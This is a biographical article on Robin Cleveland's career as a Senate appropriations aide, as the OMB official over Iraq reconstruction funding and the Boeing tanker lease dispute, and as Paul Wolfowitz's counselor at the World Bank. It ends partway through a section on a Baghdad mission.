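# Robin Cleveland: career from Senate aide to chair of the US-China Commission

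## Senate staff work for Mitch McConnell

Robin Cleveland is an American policy official who has worked in the Senate, the White House, the World Bank and a congressional commission on China. For much of that career her patron was Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky Republican who led his party in the Senate from 2007 to 2025. She was chairing the China commission in November 2024, when its annual report urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. Her posts, with dates as close as public documents allow, are:

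- By 1979: staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee.
- From 1984: various positions for McConnell, including work on the Senate Intelligence, Foreign Relations and Appropriations committees.
- By early 2003: associate director in charge of national security at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that prepares the president's budget and reviews agencies' spending plans.
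- Mid-2000s: counselor to Paul Wolfowitz, president of the World Bank from 2005 to 2007.
- From 2009: member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress. Her last listed term ran to December 31, 2024.
- By January 2017, alongside the Commission: executive director of the Office of Student Life at George Washington University's education school. She later earned a PhD in counseling and became a psychotherapist in private practice.

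Much of this list comes from two biographies that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published, one of them the January 2017 version on its *Commission Members* page. Both name her three Senate committees but give no years. Hearing volumes, expense reports and an inspector general's report supply some of the missing dates.

### How Congress makes a foreign aid bill

Congress funds foreign aid through appropriations, yearly laws that give agencies money and attach conditions to it. A separate type of law, an authorization, sets up a program and permits spending on it but supplies no money. The foreign operations bill was one of 13 regular appropriations bills Congress passed each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for FY1998*.

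Appropriators can propose less money than Congress has authorized, as they did for the Peace Corps in 1999. Both houses passed, and President Clinton signed, a bill that authorized a 12 percent increase in the agency's funding, to $270 million. The Senate's foreign operations bill then offered $220 million, $20 million less than the Peace Corps already had. Senator Paul Coverdell, chairman of the authorizing panel, protested in the Congressional Record (1999) that the cut would shrink the corps from 6,700 volunteers to 5,700.

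Each year's spending bill starts with the president's request, which agency heads defend at hearings. Congress then sets an overall budget, and each appropriations subcommittee gets a share to divide. That share can matter more than the request. At a hearing in February 1997, McConnell, who chaired the foreign operations subcommittee, urged the head of the Agency for International Development (USAID) to make his case to the Budget Committee very soon, because that committee's decisions would limit how much the subcommittee could spend.

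The subcommittee drafts the bill within its share and adds instructions on how the money can be used. An earmark reserves part of an account for a named purpose. For example, McConnell and Patrick Leahy, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, amended the 1999 bill to set aside $3.5 million of Ukraine's aid for destroying stockpiled landmines, according to the amendment's text in the Congressional Record. A condition ties money to someone's conduct. McConnell told the Senate in June 1999 that the same bill made funds for Russia depend on "total cooperation with NATO in Kosovo". The bill also declared Serbia a terrorist state. McConnell explained in the Congressional Record (1999) that this would stop the administration from giving Belgrade bilateral aid or supporting multilateral aid to it.

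Appropriators can also make recommendations in the report that accompanies a bill. These generally lack the force of law, but agencies have a reason to follow them because they must request money again the next year. Agencies do not always do so. In 1996 the subcommittee's report recommended ending most grant programs for Russia, but the administration's next request included a large increase for Russia.

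The House passes its own version, and a conference of members from both chambers negotiates a single text. A majority of the negotiators from each chamber signed the report on the fiscal 2001 bill before the Senate took it up in October 2000, according to the Congressional Record. A conference can remove the provisions either chamber wanted most, as it did in the autumn of 1997, when negotiators deadlocked over House restrictions on international family planning and Senate money for a lending arrangement at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They dropped both on November 12, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House approved the result that day by 333 to 76, the Senate followed by voice vote on November 13, and Clinton signed it on November 26.

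Appropriators can also add guidance in conference, through the statement negotiators issue with their text. In 1999 a colleague asked McConnell about a plan to sell IMF gold to pay for debt relief. McConnell opposed it and promised that the statement would repeat that no sale could go forward without approval from Congress.

Congress can skip some of these steps. According to the USAID Alumni Association's *May 19 mtg of Alex Carnes of SACFO with UAA* (2026), Carnes, who now directs the subcommittee's staff, explained how appropriators produced the fiscal 2026 bill even though the Senate had been unable to introduce its own version, which was unprecedented. Appropriators can evidently produce a bill without a public Senate draft, but they still need people who know the accounts and can negotiate a text.

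### Where a senior aide gains influence

A senator's personal office handles the senator's own business and that of the home state, while committee aides work on the committee's bills and hearings. The chairman or the senior minority member usually picks these aides, and they answer to whoever picked them. They cannot vote or offer amendments. Their influence comes from preparing the choices that senators make, such as which requests fit within the spending total, how tightly to word a condition, and what to concede to the House.

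The foreign operations subcommittee had very few staff. The Senate Appropriations Committee's volume of 1997 hearings, *Foreign Operations, Export Financing, and Related Programs Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1998* (1998), lists fourteen senators on the panel and three professional staff: Cleveland, Will Smith and, for the minority, Tim Rieser. Five of the fourteen senators attended the opening hearing, on a bill of more than $12 billion. Leahy remarked that day on how many senators asked the subcommittee to fund particular programs. As the only two majority aides, Cleveland and Smith must have done much of the sorting of these requests.

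Members acknowledged this kind of help. When Sonny Callahan, chair of the House counterpart, presented his 1997 bill, he thanked Nancy Pelosi, the panel's senior Democrat, and her staff "for their help in crafting this bill", according to the Congressional Record.

Staff could also work with some independence from their superiors. Steven Cortese directed the Senate Appropriations staff and also ran the staff of its defense panel. He told Government Executive's *Senate Appropriations Committee Staff Biographies* (1999) that his defense aides could "work without much interference" from him. The same profile reported praise for Cortese's grasp of his own chairman's views. Aides need that understanding to work independently, because a bargain they make holds only if the senator supports it.

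### From the Intelligence Committee to Appropriations

Cleveland worked in the Senate before McConnell did. She and James Roche, a future secretary of the Air Force, were both on the Intelligence Committee's staff in 1979, according to testimony in the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Misuse of Public Office* (2005). McConnell was elected in November 1984 and took office the following January. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) said that he hired her in 1984, so she joined him at the start of his Senate career.

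These dates don't quite fit the Commission's biographies, which list the Intelligence Committee among her positions for McConnell. She may have served there twice, or the biographies may have counted an earlier job as part of the McConnell years. Her work on the Foreign Relations Committee is even harder to place, since the biographies name the committee but don't describe her duties.

Her work on Appropriations is better documented. McConnell was the senior Republican on the foreign operations subcommittee in 1993, while Democrats held the Senate, and he was chairman by 1995. Cleveland was on the subcommittee's professional staff for the 1997 hearings. A second Senate Appropriations Committee volume from the same Congress lists her again, with Jennifer Chartrand as the other majority aide. Cleveland's name comes first in both volumes. Alphabetical order would have put Chartrand first in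 the second, so the order probably reflects rank. Neither list gives anyone the title of subcommittee staff director, which Carnes holds today, so the evidence only supports calling Cleveland a "senior majority aide."

Expense reports give some indication of how closely Cleveland and McConnell worked. Each claimed $625 per country, or $2,500 in total, for travel to Cambodia, Indonesia, Australia and New Zealand between January and March 1999, according to the Congressional Record (1999). An amended report in the Congressional Record (2000) keeps the four countries and the total but lists all the money under Australia. In the same quarter, Leahy and Rieser claimed for Cuba, while Cortese, Chartrand and a third aide claimed for South Africa, Uganda and Kenya, where no senator was listed. Staff could evidently travel without a senator, but Cleveland went with the chairman. The reports cover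 only expenses, not whom the pair met or what came of the trip.

McConnell appointed Cleveland to the Commission in 2009, after she had left his staff, and in 2024 she thanked him for having "offered me multiple opportunities since then to serve our country".

### Aid to Russia and its neighbors

The longest-running dispute in the subcommittee during these years concerned the former Soviet republics, known in Washington as the newly independent states (NIS). McConnell (1995), in *NIS Aid*, recalled working closely with the Clinton administration in 1993 to draft and pass a $2.5 billion package, two thirds of it for Russia. He calculated that by 1995 Russia had received $8.4 billion of the $11.5 billion in aid, loans and credits that had gone to all the republics.

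McConnell returned to the subject at the February 1997 hearing, with Cleveland on the staff. The administration had asked for $13.3 billion for foreign operations, $1 billion more than the year before. He welcomed the total, which he and Leahy had sought for three years, but said that even a 9 percent rise might not make up for a decade in which funding had fallen by nearly 40 percent. He also objected to how the administration had divided the money. Nearly all the increase would go to Russia and to overdue payments to international financial institutions, while most of the other former Soviet republics would get the same or less and child survival programs would lose money. He called this "a bias toward Moscow" and argued that the United States could not buy Russia's way out of its economic crisis.

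J. Brian Atwood, the USAID administrator, defended an additional $275 million for the region as a way to wind aid down. The money would help companies find financing, remove obstacles to trade and investment, and support civic institutions. Technical assistance could then taper off as private capital arrived. Atwood and McConnell agreed that aid to Russia should shrink, but Atwood thought further investment would make that possible sooner, while McConnell thought the neighboring states had a better claim on the money. The 1999 bill continued McConnell's approach by including a condition on Russia and an earmark for Ukraine.

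Burma was another of McConnell's causes. In 1995 he led a bipartisan group that pressed for immediate, mandatory economic sanctions on its military government, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi supported the effort, but the White House did not welcome it. The Clinton administration later adopted sanctions that banned new investment but let most existing projects continue. Fox News' *Sen. Mitch McConnell Is Longtime Ally of Myanmar's Dissidents* credits his leading role on the foreign aid panel with keeping the country on the agendas of the State Department and the White House when few others paid attention.

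It is hard to tell how much of this was Cleveland's work, because there is little public record of her part in it. As the senior majority aide in 1997, she very likely handled the Russia and NIS accounts, and she was still on the Appropriations staff in early 1999, a few months before that year's bill reached the floor. But the speeches and amendments carry senators' names. McConnell traced his interest in Burma to something he read in the early 1990s, which doesn't suggest that an aide prompted it. It would be a mistake to assume either that his positions were hers or that she had no influence on them.

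She next moved to OMB under President George W. Bush, where agencies' budgets are worked on before Congress sees them. Atwood had described OMB's influence to the subcommittee in 1997, when he said that it had rated USAID's performance-based budget the best any agency had submitted and that he thought this was why USAID had come through the budget round relatively well.

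## The White House budget office: Iraq funding and the Boeing tanker lease

Cleveland was OMB's associate director for national security programs from March 2001 to June 2005, according to *Hard Lessons* (2009), the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction's official history of the American effort to rebuild Iraq. The New Yorker has given 2002 as the year she started, but the dates in *Hard Lessons* are probably more reliable because they include months.

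### What an associate director can do

While preparing the president's budget request, OMB can cut or change what an agency wants, or ask for a better justification. After Congress appropriates the money, OMB apportions it, or releases it to agencies in stages, and can hold some back until an agency explains its spending plans. An associate director runs this work for a group of agencies. Cleveland's group covered defense, intelligence and foreign affairs.

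The job was a political appointment that did not need Senate confirmation. Cleveland worked under the director, first Mitch Daniels and from June 2003 Joshua Bolten. Her career staff included Kathleen Peroff, who was deputy associate director for national security from 1984 to 2013, according to the White House Transition Project's *OMB an Insiders Guide* (2024). Cleveland could therefore draw on people who knew the accounts well, but the director, the cabinet or the president could always make a large decision instead of her.

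In May 2003 James Roche, her old colleague from the Intelligence Committee staff and by then secretary of the Air Force, told an executive at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman that she was "in charge of defense and intel at OMB". In sworn testimony to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General the next year, he called her "a staffer" and "the third tier person", without the power to change OMB's position on a major contract. He had a reason to play up her importance the first time and to play it down the second, but both descriptions were partly true. She could approve sums that were small by the standards of a war and hold up larger ones with questions, but she could not settle a dispute between OMB and a cabinet department on her own.

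### Preparing for postwar Iraq

In September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq, Cleveland began leading an interagency group on how a war might disrupt supplies of food, water and shelter. She co-chaired it with Elliott Abrams, a senior director at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. The group met every week in Cleveland's office and included officials from USAID, the CIA, the military's Joint Staff and five cabinet departments. They most feared that Saddam Hussein would use chemical or biological weapons and that hundreds of thousands or even millions of Iraqis would flee.

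Money for emergencies like this was easy to get. Cleveland authorized up to $200 million for the United Nations World Food Program to survey roads, find warehouses and position trucks, supplies and staff. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction calls this the first American down payment on postwar Iraq. It is also the clearest example of Cleveland approving a large sum herself.

Other questions went to more senior officials. Several members of the group wanted to end UN control of the Oil-for-Food Program, under which Iraq sold oil to pay for monthly food rations. State Department and USAID officials argued for keeping UN control. After several rounds of discussion, the NSC's Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials from the main national security agencies, left the UN in charge.

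Rebuilding was more contentious. Cleveland insisted that the United States would repair only war damage and that a new Iraqi government would do most of the rest with its oil revenues. USAID planners thought a stable Iraq would need far more American money. Agency officials privately predicted a cost of $90 billion over three to five years, but they did not think their superiors would consider a plan on that scale.

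The two sides also disagreed about how to measure progress. Cleveland wanted to count the schools the United States repaired. USAID's education specialists preferred the percentage of children attending school, since a repaired building might stand empty. Cleveland's measure prevailed. Officials often had to set targets with little information. Christopher Milligan, a USAID planner, had four hours to work out how many miles of road the agency could repair or reopen. He made a best estimate using USAID's reference library, and it became a formal goal of about 2,200 kilometers. The deadline may not have come from Cleveland, but the official history presents it as typical of the pressure she put on planners.

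By December the group had settled on assumptions that one participant recalled as a short war, little damage and enough oil revenue to pay for almost all of the reconstruction. The group had asked for a briefing on how the military would keep public order but never received one. The Defense Department maintained that it had postwar security under control. On December 10, Cleveland and Abrams presented their recommendations to the Deputies Committee, with a secure environment as the first assumption. The committee told USAID to go ahead with detailed planning.

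Cleveland lost control of the planning on January 20, 2003, when President Bush gave the Defense Department responsibility for managing postwar Iraq. Andrew Natsios, the head of USAID, recalled that "all of a sudden Robin and Elliot go away". Pentagon officials told the NSC staff to stay out, and the new office under Jay Garner, a retired general, moved into its rooms 56 days before the war began.

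The official history concludes that the government planned for the worst humanitarian outcome and the best reconstruction outcome. Cleveland bears some responsibility for the optimism about reconstruction, because she argued for the narrow view and USAID's planners never took their disagreements with her to a higher level. But the whole administration wanted to avoid nation building, and her group's assumptions depended on military and political plans she did not control. The account of her manner also comes mostly from people she was pressing. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction's notes for these passages cite interviews with officials from USAID, the NSC and the Pentagon, but none with Cleveland.

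### Paying for reconstruction

Congress provided the first large sum for Iraq in April 2003. *Iraq*, a Congressional Research Service analysis (Tarnoff, 2003), puts it at $2.48 billion, of which $743 million went to relief and $1.7 billion to reconstruction. Another $489 million for oil repairs went through the Pentagon's budget. By then USAID had already signed contracts and drawn $110 million from its other accounts to cover them. Congress gave the president control of the new fund, which gave OMB a say in how agencies used it.

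The idea that Iraq would pay for itself was abandoned by the end of the summer. In early August, Paul Bremer, who ran the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led administration in Baghdad, approved a request for $20.3 billion, which his planners had cut down from a list of projects worth about $27 billion. Bolten, the OMB director, objected on August 15 because the White House had already told Congress that it would not ask for more that year. He wanted a detailed justification first. The CPA supplied one by the end of the month, and on September 7 Bush announced an $87 billion request for Iraq and Afghanistan that included the full $20.3 billion.

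Congress reduced the administration's request for Iraq aid. The House voted for $18.65 billion and the Senate for $18.45 billion, according to Tarnoff, after removing items such as new prisons, trash trucks and a children's hospital. The Senate also wanted to make $10 billion of the aid a loan, and the administration threatened a veto. The final law, in early November, provided $18.4 billion.

Cleveland's best-documented intervention came the next month, when OMB called a meeting on the CPA's list of projects. She was skeptical of the list, which put most of the money into large-scale construction. According to Natsios, she wanted him there because she knew he would argue against parts of it. He warned that the plan left no money for elections, local government or the health system and called it "a recipe for disaster". In response, Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, and Stephen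 Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, ordered the CPA to keep $4 billion in reserve. Two weeks later Bremer phoned Natsios and accused him of destroying the plan.

Natsios is the source for Cleveland's motive, and because he had won the argument, he may have remembered her as more of an ally than she was. If he was right, the episode shows how someone in her position could influence a decision that others were responsible for making. She and Natsios had disagreed a year earlier, when she wanted USAID to plan for less, but this time they both doubted that the CPA could spend so much money well.

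OMB also controlled when the CPA received its money. It released none of the $18.4 billion until the CPA submitted a spending plan in January 2004. The office that Bremer had created to manage the projects waited two months for its first $10 million. Dov Zakheim, the Pentagon's comptroller, complained that "OMB became kind of a black hole" and released money unpredictably. When OMB sent the project plan to Congress on January 5, it moved $150 million from the new Iraqi army to border enforcement and $25 million from witness protection to democracy projects.

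By the end of June 2004, the CPA's project office had spent only $366 million. OMB's caution was one reason, but the Pentagon also did not award the main construction contracts until March, and security in Iraq was getting worse. Zakheim blamed OMB as a whole without singling out Cleveland. Her division handled these accounts, so she very probably contributed to the delays, but it is not clear which of them she ordered.

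Her part in Bush's emergency plan for AIDS relief is harder to trace. Bolten, then a White House deputy chief of staff, assembled the team that began work on it in early 2002, according to Statecraft's *How to Save Twenty Million Lives*. The program's budget very likely went through Cleveland's division too, but that alone does not show what she contributed.

### OMB's objections to the tanker lease

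While working on Iraq, Cleveland also represented OMB in a dispute with the Air Force. The Air Force wanted to replace its KC-135 tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight, with modified Boeing 767s. A January 2002 law let it lease up to 100 of the 767s for up to ten years each. Leasing appealed to the Air Force because it could get a new fleet without budgeting the full purchase price up front.

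OMB thought buying the planes would be cheaper than leasing them. Daniels criticized the lease in a letter to Senator John McCain in August 2002, according to FlightGlobal, which drew on internal emails that McCain later released. OMB put the cost at $26 billion, about $8 billion to $10 billion more than the Air Force projected. That October, Marvin Sambur, the Air Force's head of acquisition, warned Roche that "OMB will fight us to the death on the lease". Sambur admitted privately that the economic case was not "a slam dunk" for either leasing or buying.

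Roche pressed Cleveland directly to support the lease, often with jokes. In an email on December 20, 2002, he told her he had dreamed that Santa left OMB's approval of the lease in his stocking. OMB wasn't ready to approve it, and in February 2003 it raised concerns about the price, the contract terms, what the government would owe if it ended the lease early, and the tax effects of using a separate company to hold the deal, according to Government Executive's *E-mails prompt requests for probe of Air Force secretary*.

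### The emails of May 2003

Cleveland and Roche had dinner together that April, and she mentioned that her brother was looking for work. He had applied for a legal job at Northrop Grumman, where Roche had been an executive until 2001. On Friday, May 9, at 3:49 p.m., she emailed Roche her brother's résumé and cover letter from her OMB account and asked for "anything you can do to help".

Within about half an hour, Roche wrote to a former associate at Northrop Grumman, "I know this guy. He is good." He mentioned Cleveland's job at OMB and asked the associate to add his endorsement if the résumé looked good. Roche signed the message as secretary of the Air Force, then forwarded it to Cleveland with a note: "Give me tankers (oops, did I say that? My new deal is terrific.)" The "new deal" was probably a move to run the Army, which he had mentioned in the message.

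Northrop Grumman interviewed her brother on May 15. When he told her it had gone well, she replied, "Great hope it works before the tanker leasing issue gets fouled up." The company did not hire him. Roche's contact said he had liked her brother but thought there were better candidates.

Eight days after the interview, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the lease. The Pentagon, Boeing and OMB then reached a complex financing agreement that would have let it go ahead. This sequence looked bad because OMB had resisted the lease for most of a year, then agreed to it within weeks of its senior national security official asking the Air Force secretary for a family favor.

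Cleveland kept arguing about the cost. In June a Pentagon analysis office had calculated that leasing would cost between $1.9 billion and $6 billion more than buying, and OMB wanted the lower figure included in the report on the lease that the administration still had to send Congress. On July 8 Sambur complained to Roche that Cleveland had wanted the figure in the main text and that Michael Wynne, the acting undersecretary of defense, had persuaded her to accept a footnote, according to HeraldNet. Roche called the paragraph about the figure "a bureaucratic trick" to embarrass Rumsfeld and the Air Force.

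They disagreed about which purchase to compare with the lease. The report's main estimate was that leasing would cost $150 million more than buying. The difference rose to $1.9 billion if Congress let the Air Force buy the planes under a multiyear contract, which usually lowers the price. Roche objected that the Air Force could not afford to buy them on those terms without giving up combat capability, and he eventually proposed adding that point to the footnote. Cleveland settled for less than she wanted, but she insisted on a figure that Roche feared McCain would use against the lease.

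The lease failed for other reasons. In September 2003 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee joined McCain in blocking the original plan. On November 24 Boeing fired Darleen Druyun, a former Air Force official who had negotiated her job at the company while overseeing its contracts. She was later sentenced to nine months in prison. Congress cut the plan to 20 leased and 80 purchased planes, and in October 2004 its negotiators agreed to ban the lease.

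### The inspector general's report

Senators learned of Cleveland's emails only in September 2004, when OMB gave them to the Armed Services Committee. The Air Force had left the exchange out of its own submission because a member of Roche's staff decided it contained no substantive discussion of the lease. On September 13, Senators John Warner, Carl Levin and McCain wrote to Rumsfeld that the exchange was "extremely troubling". They were concerned that Roche's favor might have influenced OMB's review and that the Air Force had kept the email from them.

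The Pentagon's inspector general reported on January 27, 2005. The investigation was into Roche, because the office had no authority over OMB's staff. It reached four conclusions:

- Roche broke ethics rules by using his official title to recommend a private job applicant.
- He broke a related rule by sending the recommendation over a government communications system.
- He did not improperly withhold the email from the Senate.
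- His recommendation did not improperly influence OMB's assessment of the lease.

Roche disputed the ethics findings, arguing that nobody could have mistaken a friendly email for an official endorsement. The inspector general stood by the findings but recommended no action, since Roche was leaving the Pentagon.

The fourth conclusion is worded more firmly than the evidence allows. In the body of the report, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General wrote that its "limited investigative work found no evidence" that the favor had changed Cleveland's position or OMB's. Investigators did not interview anyone at OMB or see its internal files. OMB agreed only to written answers from Cleveland and two colleagues about their recollections of the email exchange. The inquiry could therefore have missed any evidence of influence.

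Cleveland denied that there was a quid pro quo. She wrote that she had no personal position on the lease and represented OMB's, and that OMB's concerns had stayed the same until Boeing and the Air Force changed the terms enough to satisfy the administration. She took "Give me tankers" as a repeat of what Roche had been telling her for months, and wrote that she "sensed no quid pro quo meaning". She couldn't recall precisely what she had meant by her "fouled up" email, but suggested that she was reacting to a disappointing meeting with Roche that day, after which she thought the lease would not go through. She denied that the lease's fate would or should affect her brother's chances.

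Her two colleagues supported her. OMB's assistant director for budget review, presumably Richard Emery, wrote that she "fought hard" for a good price "to the very end". The White House Transition Project lists Emery in that post from 1986 to 2005. The chief of the budget concepts branch wrote that OMB pushed for the lowest possible price both before and after the emails. Both denied knowing of the exchange at the time.

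The dispute over the July footnote fits this account, since an official who had traded away her position would have had little reason to demand a figure that could stop the deal. The disappointing meeting also fits, and the inspector general relied on it, but the description of it came from Cleveland herself. The July report put the total cost at $21 billion, $5 billion below OMB's first estimate. The difference might reflect the better terms she described or a concession by OMB, and only OMB's files could show which.

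Roche's defense is hard to reconcile with hers. He testified that "the OMB part was done" by the time of the favor, apart from the price, while she called the lease the "number one issue" between OMB and the Air Force in that period. If she was right, she had asked for help from the official whose largest request she was reviewing. Her email to her brother also suggests she thought a fight over the lease might hurt his chances. Asking for Roche's help was poor judgment, but it isn't evidence that she traded her position for the favor.

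The inspector general could not decide whether Cleveland herself had broken any rule. An OMB spokesman told Government Executive that the Office of Government Ethics and OMB's own ethics council had both concluded informally that the emails did not indicate a violation of the conflict-of-interest laws. OMB nevertheless referred the matter to the Justice Department in the autumn of 2004 because of the senators' concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Official Is Cleared in Tanker Deal* confirmed that November that the referral covered both Roche and Cleveland. Neither account gives an outcome. Cleveland stayed at OMB until June 2005 and then went to work for Wolfowitz at the World Bank.

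## Adviser to Paul Wolfowitz at the World Bank

President Bush nominated Wolfowitz to lead the World Bank in March 2005. The Bank's executive directors selected him on March 31, according to GlobalMarkets' *World Bank executive directors confirm Wolfowitz' nomination* (2005). He took office in June and soon afterward hired Cleveland, whom he already knew from their work on Iraq.

In an April 2005 survey, nearly 90 percent of World Bank employees opposed Wolfowitz's nomination, Cassidy (2007) reported in *The Next Crusade*, an article for The New Yorker. Many people associated Wolfowitz with the decision to invade Iraq, and some feared he would use the Bank to serve American policy. Cleveland had worked on the war's budget, so her hiring was unlikely to reassure them.

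### How the Bank is run

The Bank lends to poor and middle-income countries, and at that time it lent about $25 billion a year. Its president manages daily operations and is responsible for hiring and dismissing staff. A board of 24 executive directors, who represent the member countries, has the final say on loans and policy and can remove the president. Each country's vote depends on how much capital it has contributed. The United States had about 16 percent of the votes, so Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, the next four largest shareholders, could together outvote it. Most of the Bank's 13,000 employees were career staff from other countries.

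Earlier presidents had chosen their principal aides from the bank's career staff. Wolfowitz instead brought in Cleveland and Kevin Kellems, a former spokesman for Vice President Dick Cheney who had also worked for Wolfowitz at the Pentagon. Staff called Wolfowitz's American advisers "the palace guard", according to a Washington Post story quoted in Truthdig's *Wolfowitz Packing World Bank With Cronies*.

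The custom mattered because career aides knew the Bank's procedures and had no obvious tie to one shareholder's government. Under the Bank's founding agreement, the president and staff owe their duty "entirely to the Bank and to no other authority", as quoted in American Thinker's *World Bank Wolfowitz Report with Wolfowitz's Response* (2007). That clause did not prevent Wolfowitz from hiring former Bush administration officials, but doing so made it harder for him to convince people that he was independent of the administration.

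### Control of access to Wolfowitz

As counselor, Cleveland had no formal authority over the Bank's departments. Her influence came from her closeness to Wolfowitz, who set broad priorities but seldom got involved in carrying them out. In September 2006 a senior executive complained in the Emerging Markets article *The trouble with the Bank* that "No vice-president can talk to the president without seeing Ms Cleveland first". The Bank declined to comment on the article.

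If this was accurate, she could affect a decision by delaying a meeting or by passing on Wolfowitz's wishes in her own words. A vice president who received an instruction from her could not easily check whether it came from Wolfowitz. One Bank veteran told Cassidy that the two aides were officially just advisers but were really "calling the shots", and that they were unaccountable because they had no direct authority.

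Johannes Linn, a former vice president of the Bank, made a similar criticism under his own name. He told Emerging Markets that it was understandable for a new president to rely on a few trusted people at first, but he called it "lethal" for advisers to deal with managers on the president's behalf, or to bypass the managers and deal directly with the Bank's clients.

By December 2006, 14 of the Bank's 29 highest-level executives had left, three of them because they had reached mandatory retirement age, according to the Bloomberg report *Wolfowitz Clashes With World Bank Staff* (Swann, 2006). Devesh Kapur, a historian of the Bank, said Wolfowitz's predecessor, James Wolfensohn, had replaced as many people, but that Wolfowitz's appointees had more political connections and less expertise. Kellems answered that change had been more gradual than most people expected and that the senior team was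 international and experienced.

How much Cleveland contributed to these departures is unclear. Shengman Zhang, a managing director, left in December 2005. A former colleague of his told Cassidy that Wolfowitz's aides had bypassed and humiliated Zhang, but did not say which aides. Others left after disagreements with Wolfowitz himself.

The complaint about expertise does not fully apply to Cleveland. Her years in the Senate and at OMB had taught her a lot about how a donor government pays for aid, but she had not made a career of running development projects in the countries that borrowed from the Bank.

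### Her manner and reputation

Cleveland had been known on Capitol Hill as "the dragon lady" because of her aggressive approach to negotiations, according to Cassidy. In *Paul Wolfowitz Busy Neo-Conning the World Bank*, an early 2006 post on the blog The Washington Note, Steve Clemons called her one of the few "genuinely monstrous personalities" among congressional staff, but he did not describe anything she had done in the Senate to justify this.

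Bank staff made similar complaints about Cleveland. A senior official told Clemons that she was shaking up staff and programs in a "tirade-style". Another staff member called her arrogant and abusive, and objected to her talking about good governance after the tanker emails. More than half a dozen current and former employees criticized her to Cassidy, and one called her "vindictive to the core".

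Cleveland conceded that she could be demanding. "I am impatient, and I apologize for that," she told him, explaining that she was trying to get important things done in a short time.

The complaints are consistent enough to suggest that many colleagues found her very hard to work with. But almost all are anonymous, and most are judgments of her character with no incident that anyone could check. Some of the people who complained also had reason to resent her, since she was helping to impose changes they opposed. Ian Vasquez of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Swann that any new president who took the job seriously would make some staff uncomfortable, but he also thought that appointing Republican aides might not have been the smartest political move.

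### The anti-corruption strategy

Cleveland's main policy work at the Bank was on its anti-corruption strategy. The Bank had long avoided the subject because its rules prohibited it from interfering in politics. Wolfensohn took it up in 1996, but he was reluctant to cut off lending because that might hurt the people the loans were meant to help. Wolfowitz was more willing to stop loans.

In September 2005 Wolfowitz withdrew an aid package for Uzbekistan, whose government had killed hundreds of protesters that May. Dennis de Tray, the Bank's director for the region, said Wolfowitz had not even consulted the regional vice president. In January 2006 Wolfowitz halted lending to Chad after it weakened a law reserving most of its oil revenue for schools, health centers and other antipoverty projects. He then suspended projects in India, Kenya and Cambodia over allegations of corruption. Lending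 resumed in these cases after the Bank and the governments settled their differences.

Critics couldn't see what rule Wolfowitz was following. They asked, for example, why he had suspended projects in India but not in Indonesia, which was more corrupt by many measures. Some suspected he was rewarding America's friends and punishing its enemies. Uzbekistan had ordered American forces out of an air base two months before it lost its package. Wolfowitz told Cassidy that nobody had instructed him to act and that he was worried only about what would happen to the Bank's money.

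The board resisted in February 2006, when Wolfowitz tried to add conditions to a debt relief agreement with Congo-Brazzaville, whose president had spent more than $300,000 on hotel rooms during a visit to New York. Bank staff had already certified that the country met the targets for provisional relief, and 22 of the 24 directors opposed the new conditions. Wolfowitz had to drop some of them.

Wolfowitz described a broader plan in Jakarta that April. Dugger (2006) reported in *World Bank Chief Outlines a War on Fraud* that it included closer monitoring of projects and more help for institutions that could hold governments accountable. The same month, the Development Committee, a group of ministers who advise the Bank, asked him for guidelines. Cleveland and others on his staff worked on the resulting paper over the summer, and it grew to more than sixty pages.

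The paper addressed a conflict between fighting corruption and lending money. Emerging Markets obtained an early version, which included the question of whether the Bank would accept slower lending, lower payments and more canceled projects while it dealt with the risks. Supporters of a hard line argued that money lost to corrupt officials did not help the poor and that governments would reform only if they expected to lose their loans. Hilary Benn, Britain's development secretary, objected that stopping aid would deny education or medical care to people who had done nothing wrong. Six days before the Bank's annual meeting in Singapore in September, he announced that Britain was withholding £50 million from the Bank in protest at the conditions it attached to aid.

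In Singapore, the Development Committee insisted that the board oversee the strategy as the Bank developed and implemented it. Cassidy called this an unprecedented public reprimand of a Bank president. The Bank then sent the paper to dozens of governments and hundreds of nongovernmental organizations for comment. Wolfowitz presented the consultation as something he valued, but the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank approves anti-corruption strategy* (2007) attributed it to pressure from civil society and several countries on the board.

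The board unanimously approved a heavily revised version of the strategy in March 2007. Management could still suspend projects when it suspected corruption, but it would consider stopping lending to a whole country only in "exceptional" circumstances. Wolfowitz also agreed to seek the board's support before trying to do that. According to *How the World Bank will fight corruption* (Villarino, 2013), the anti-corruption plans of Jim Yong Kim, a later president, were still in line with the strategy in 2013.

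Wolfowitz made the decisions to suspend lending and negotiated the concessions that won over the board. Cleveland was probably one of the paper's main authors, since she is the only drafter Cassidy named and, according to Clemons's post, she was involved in the anti-corruption work months before the paper. It is unclear which passages she wrote, or whether she wanted a tougher policy than the one the board accepted.

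### The mission to Baghdad

Wolfowitz also sent Cleveland on a fact-finding mission to Baghdad. The Wall Street Journal reported the trip in October 2006, in an article about his efforts to open a permanent Bank office there.

The Bank had evacuated its staff from Iraq in August 2003, after a bomb at the United Nations headquarters killed one of them, and had since supervised its projects from Amman, Jordan. Christiaan Poortman, the vice president for the Middle East, preferred to keep working through a team of Iraqis in Baghdad and to train Iraqi officials abroad. His former colleagues said he doubted that foreign staff confined to the fortified Green Zone would improve the projects. He also feared that spending large sums quickly would lead to waste and theft. Wolfowitz thought the Bank could not properly advise Iraqi policymakers from another country.

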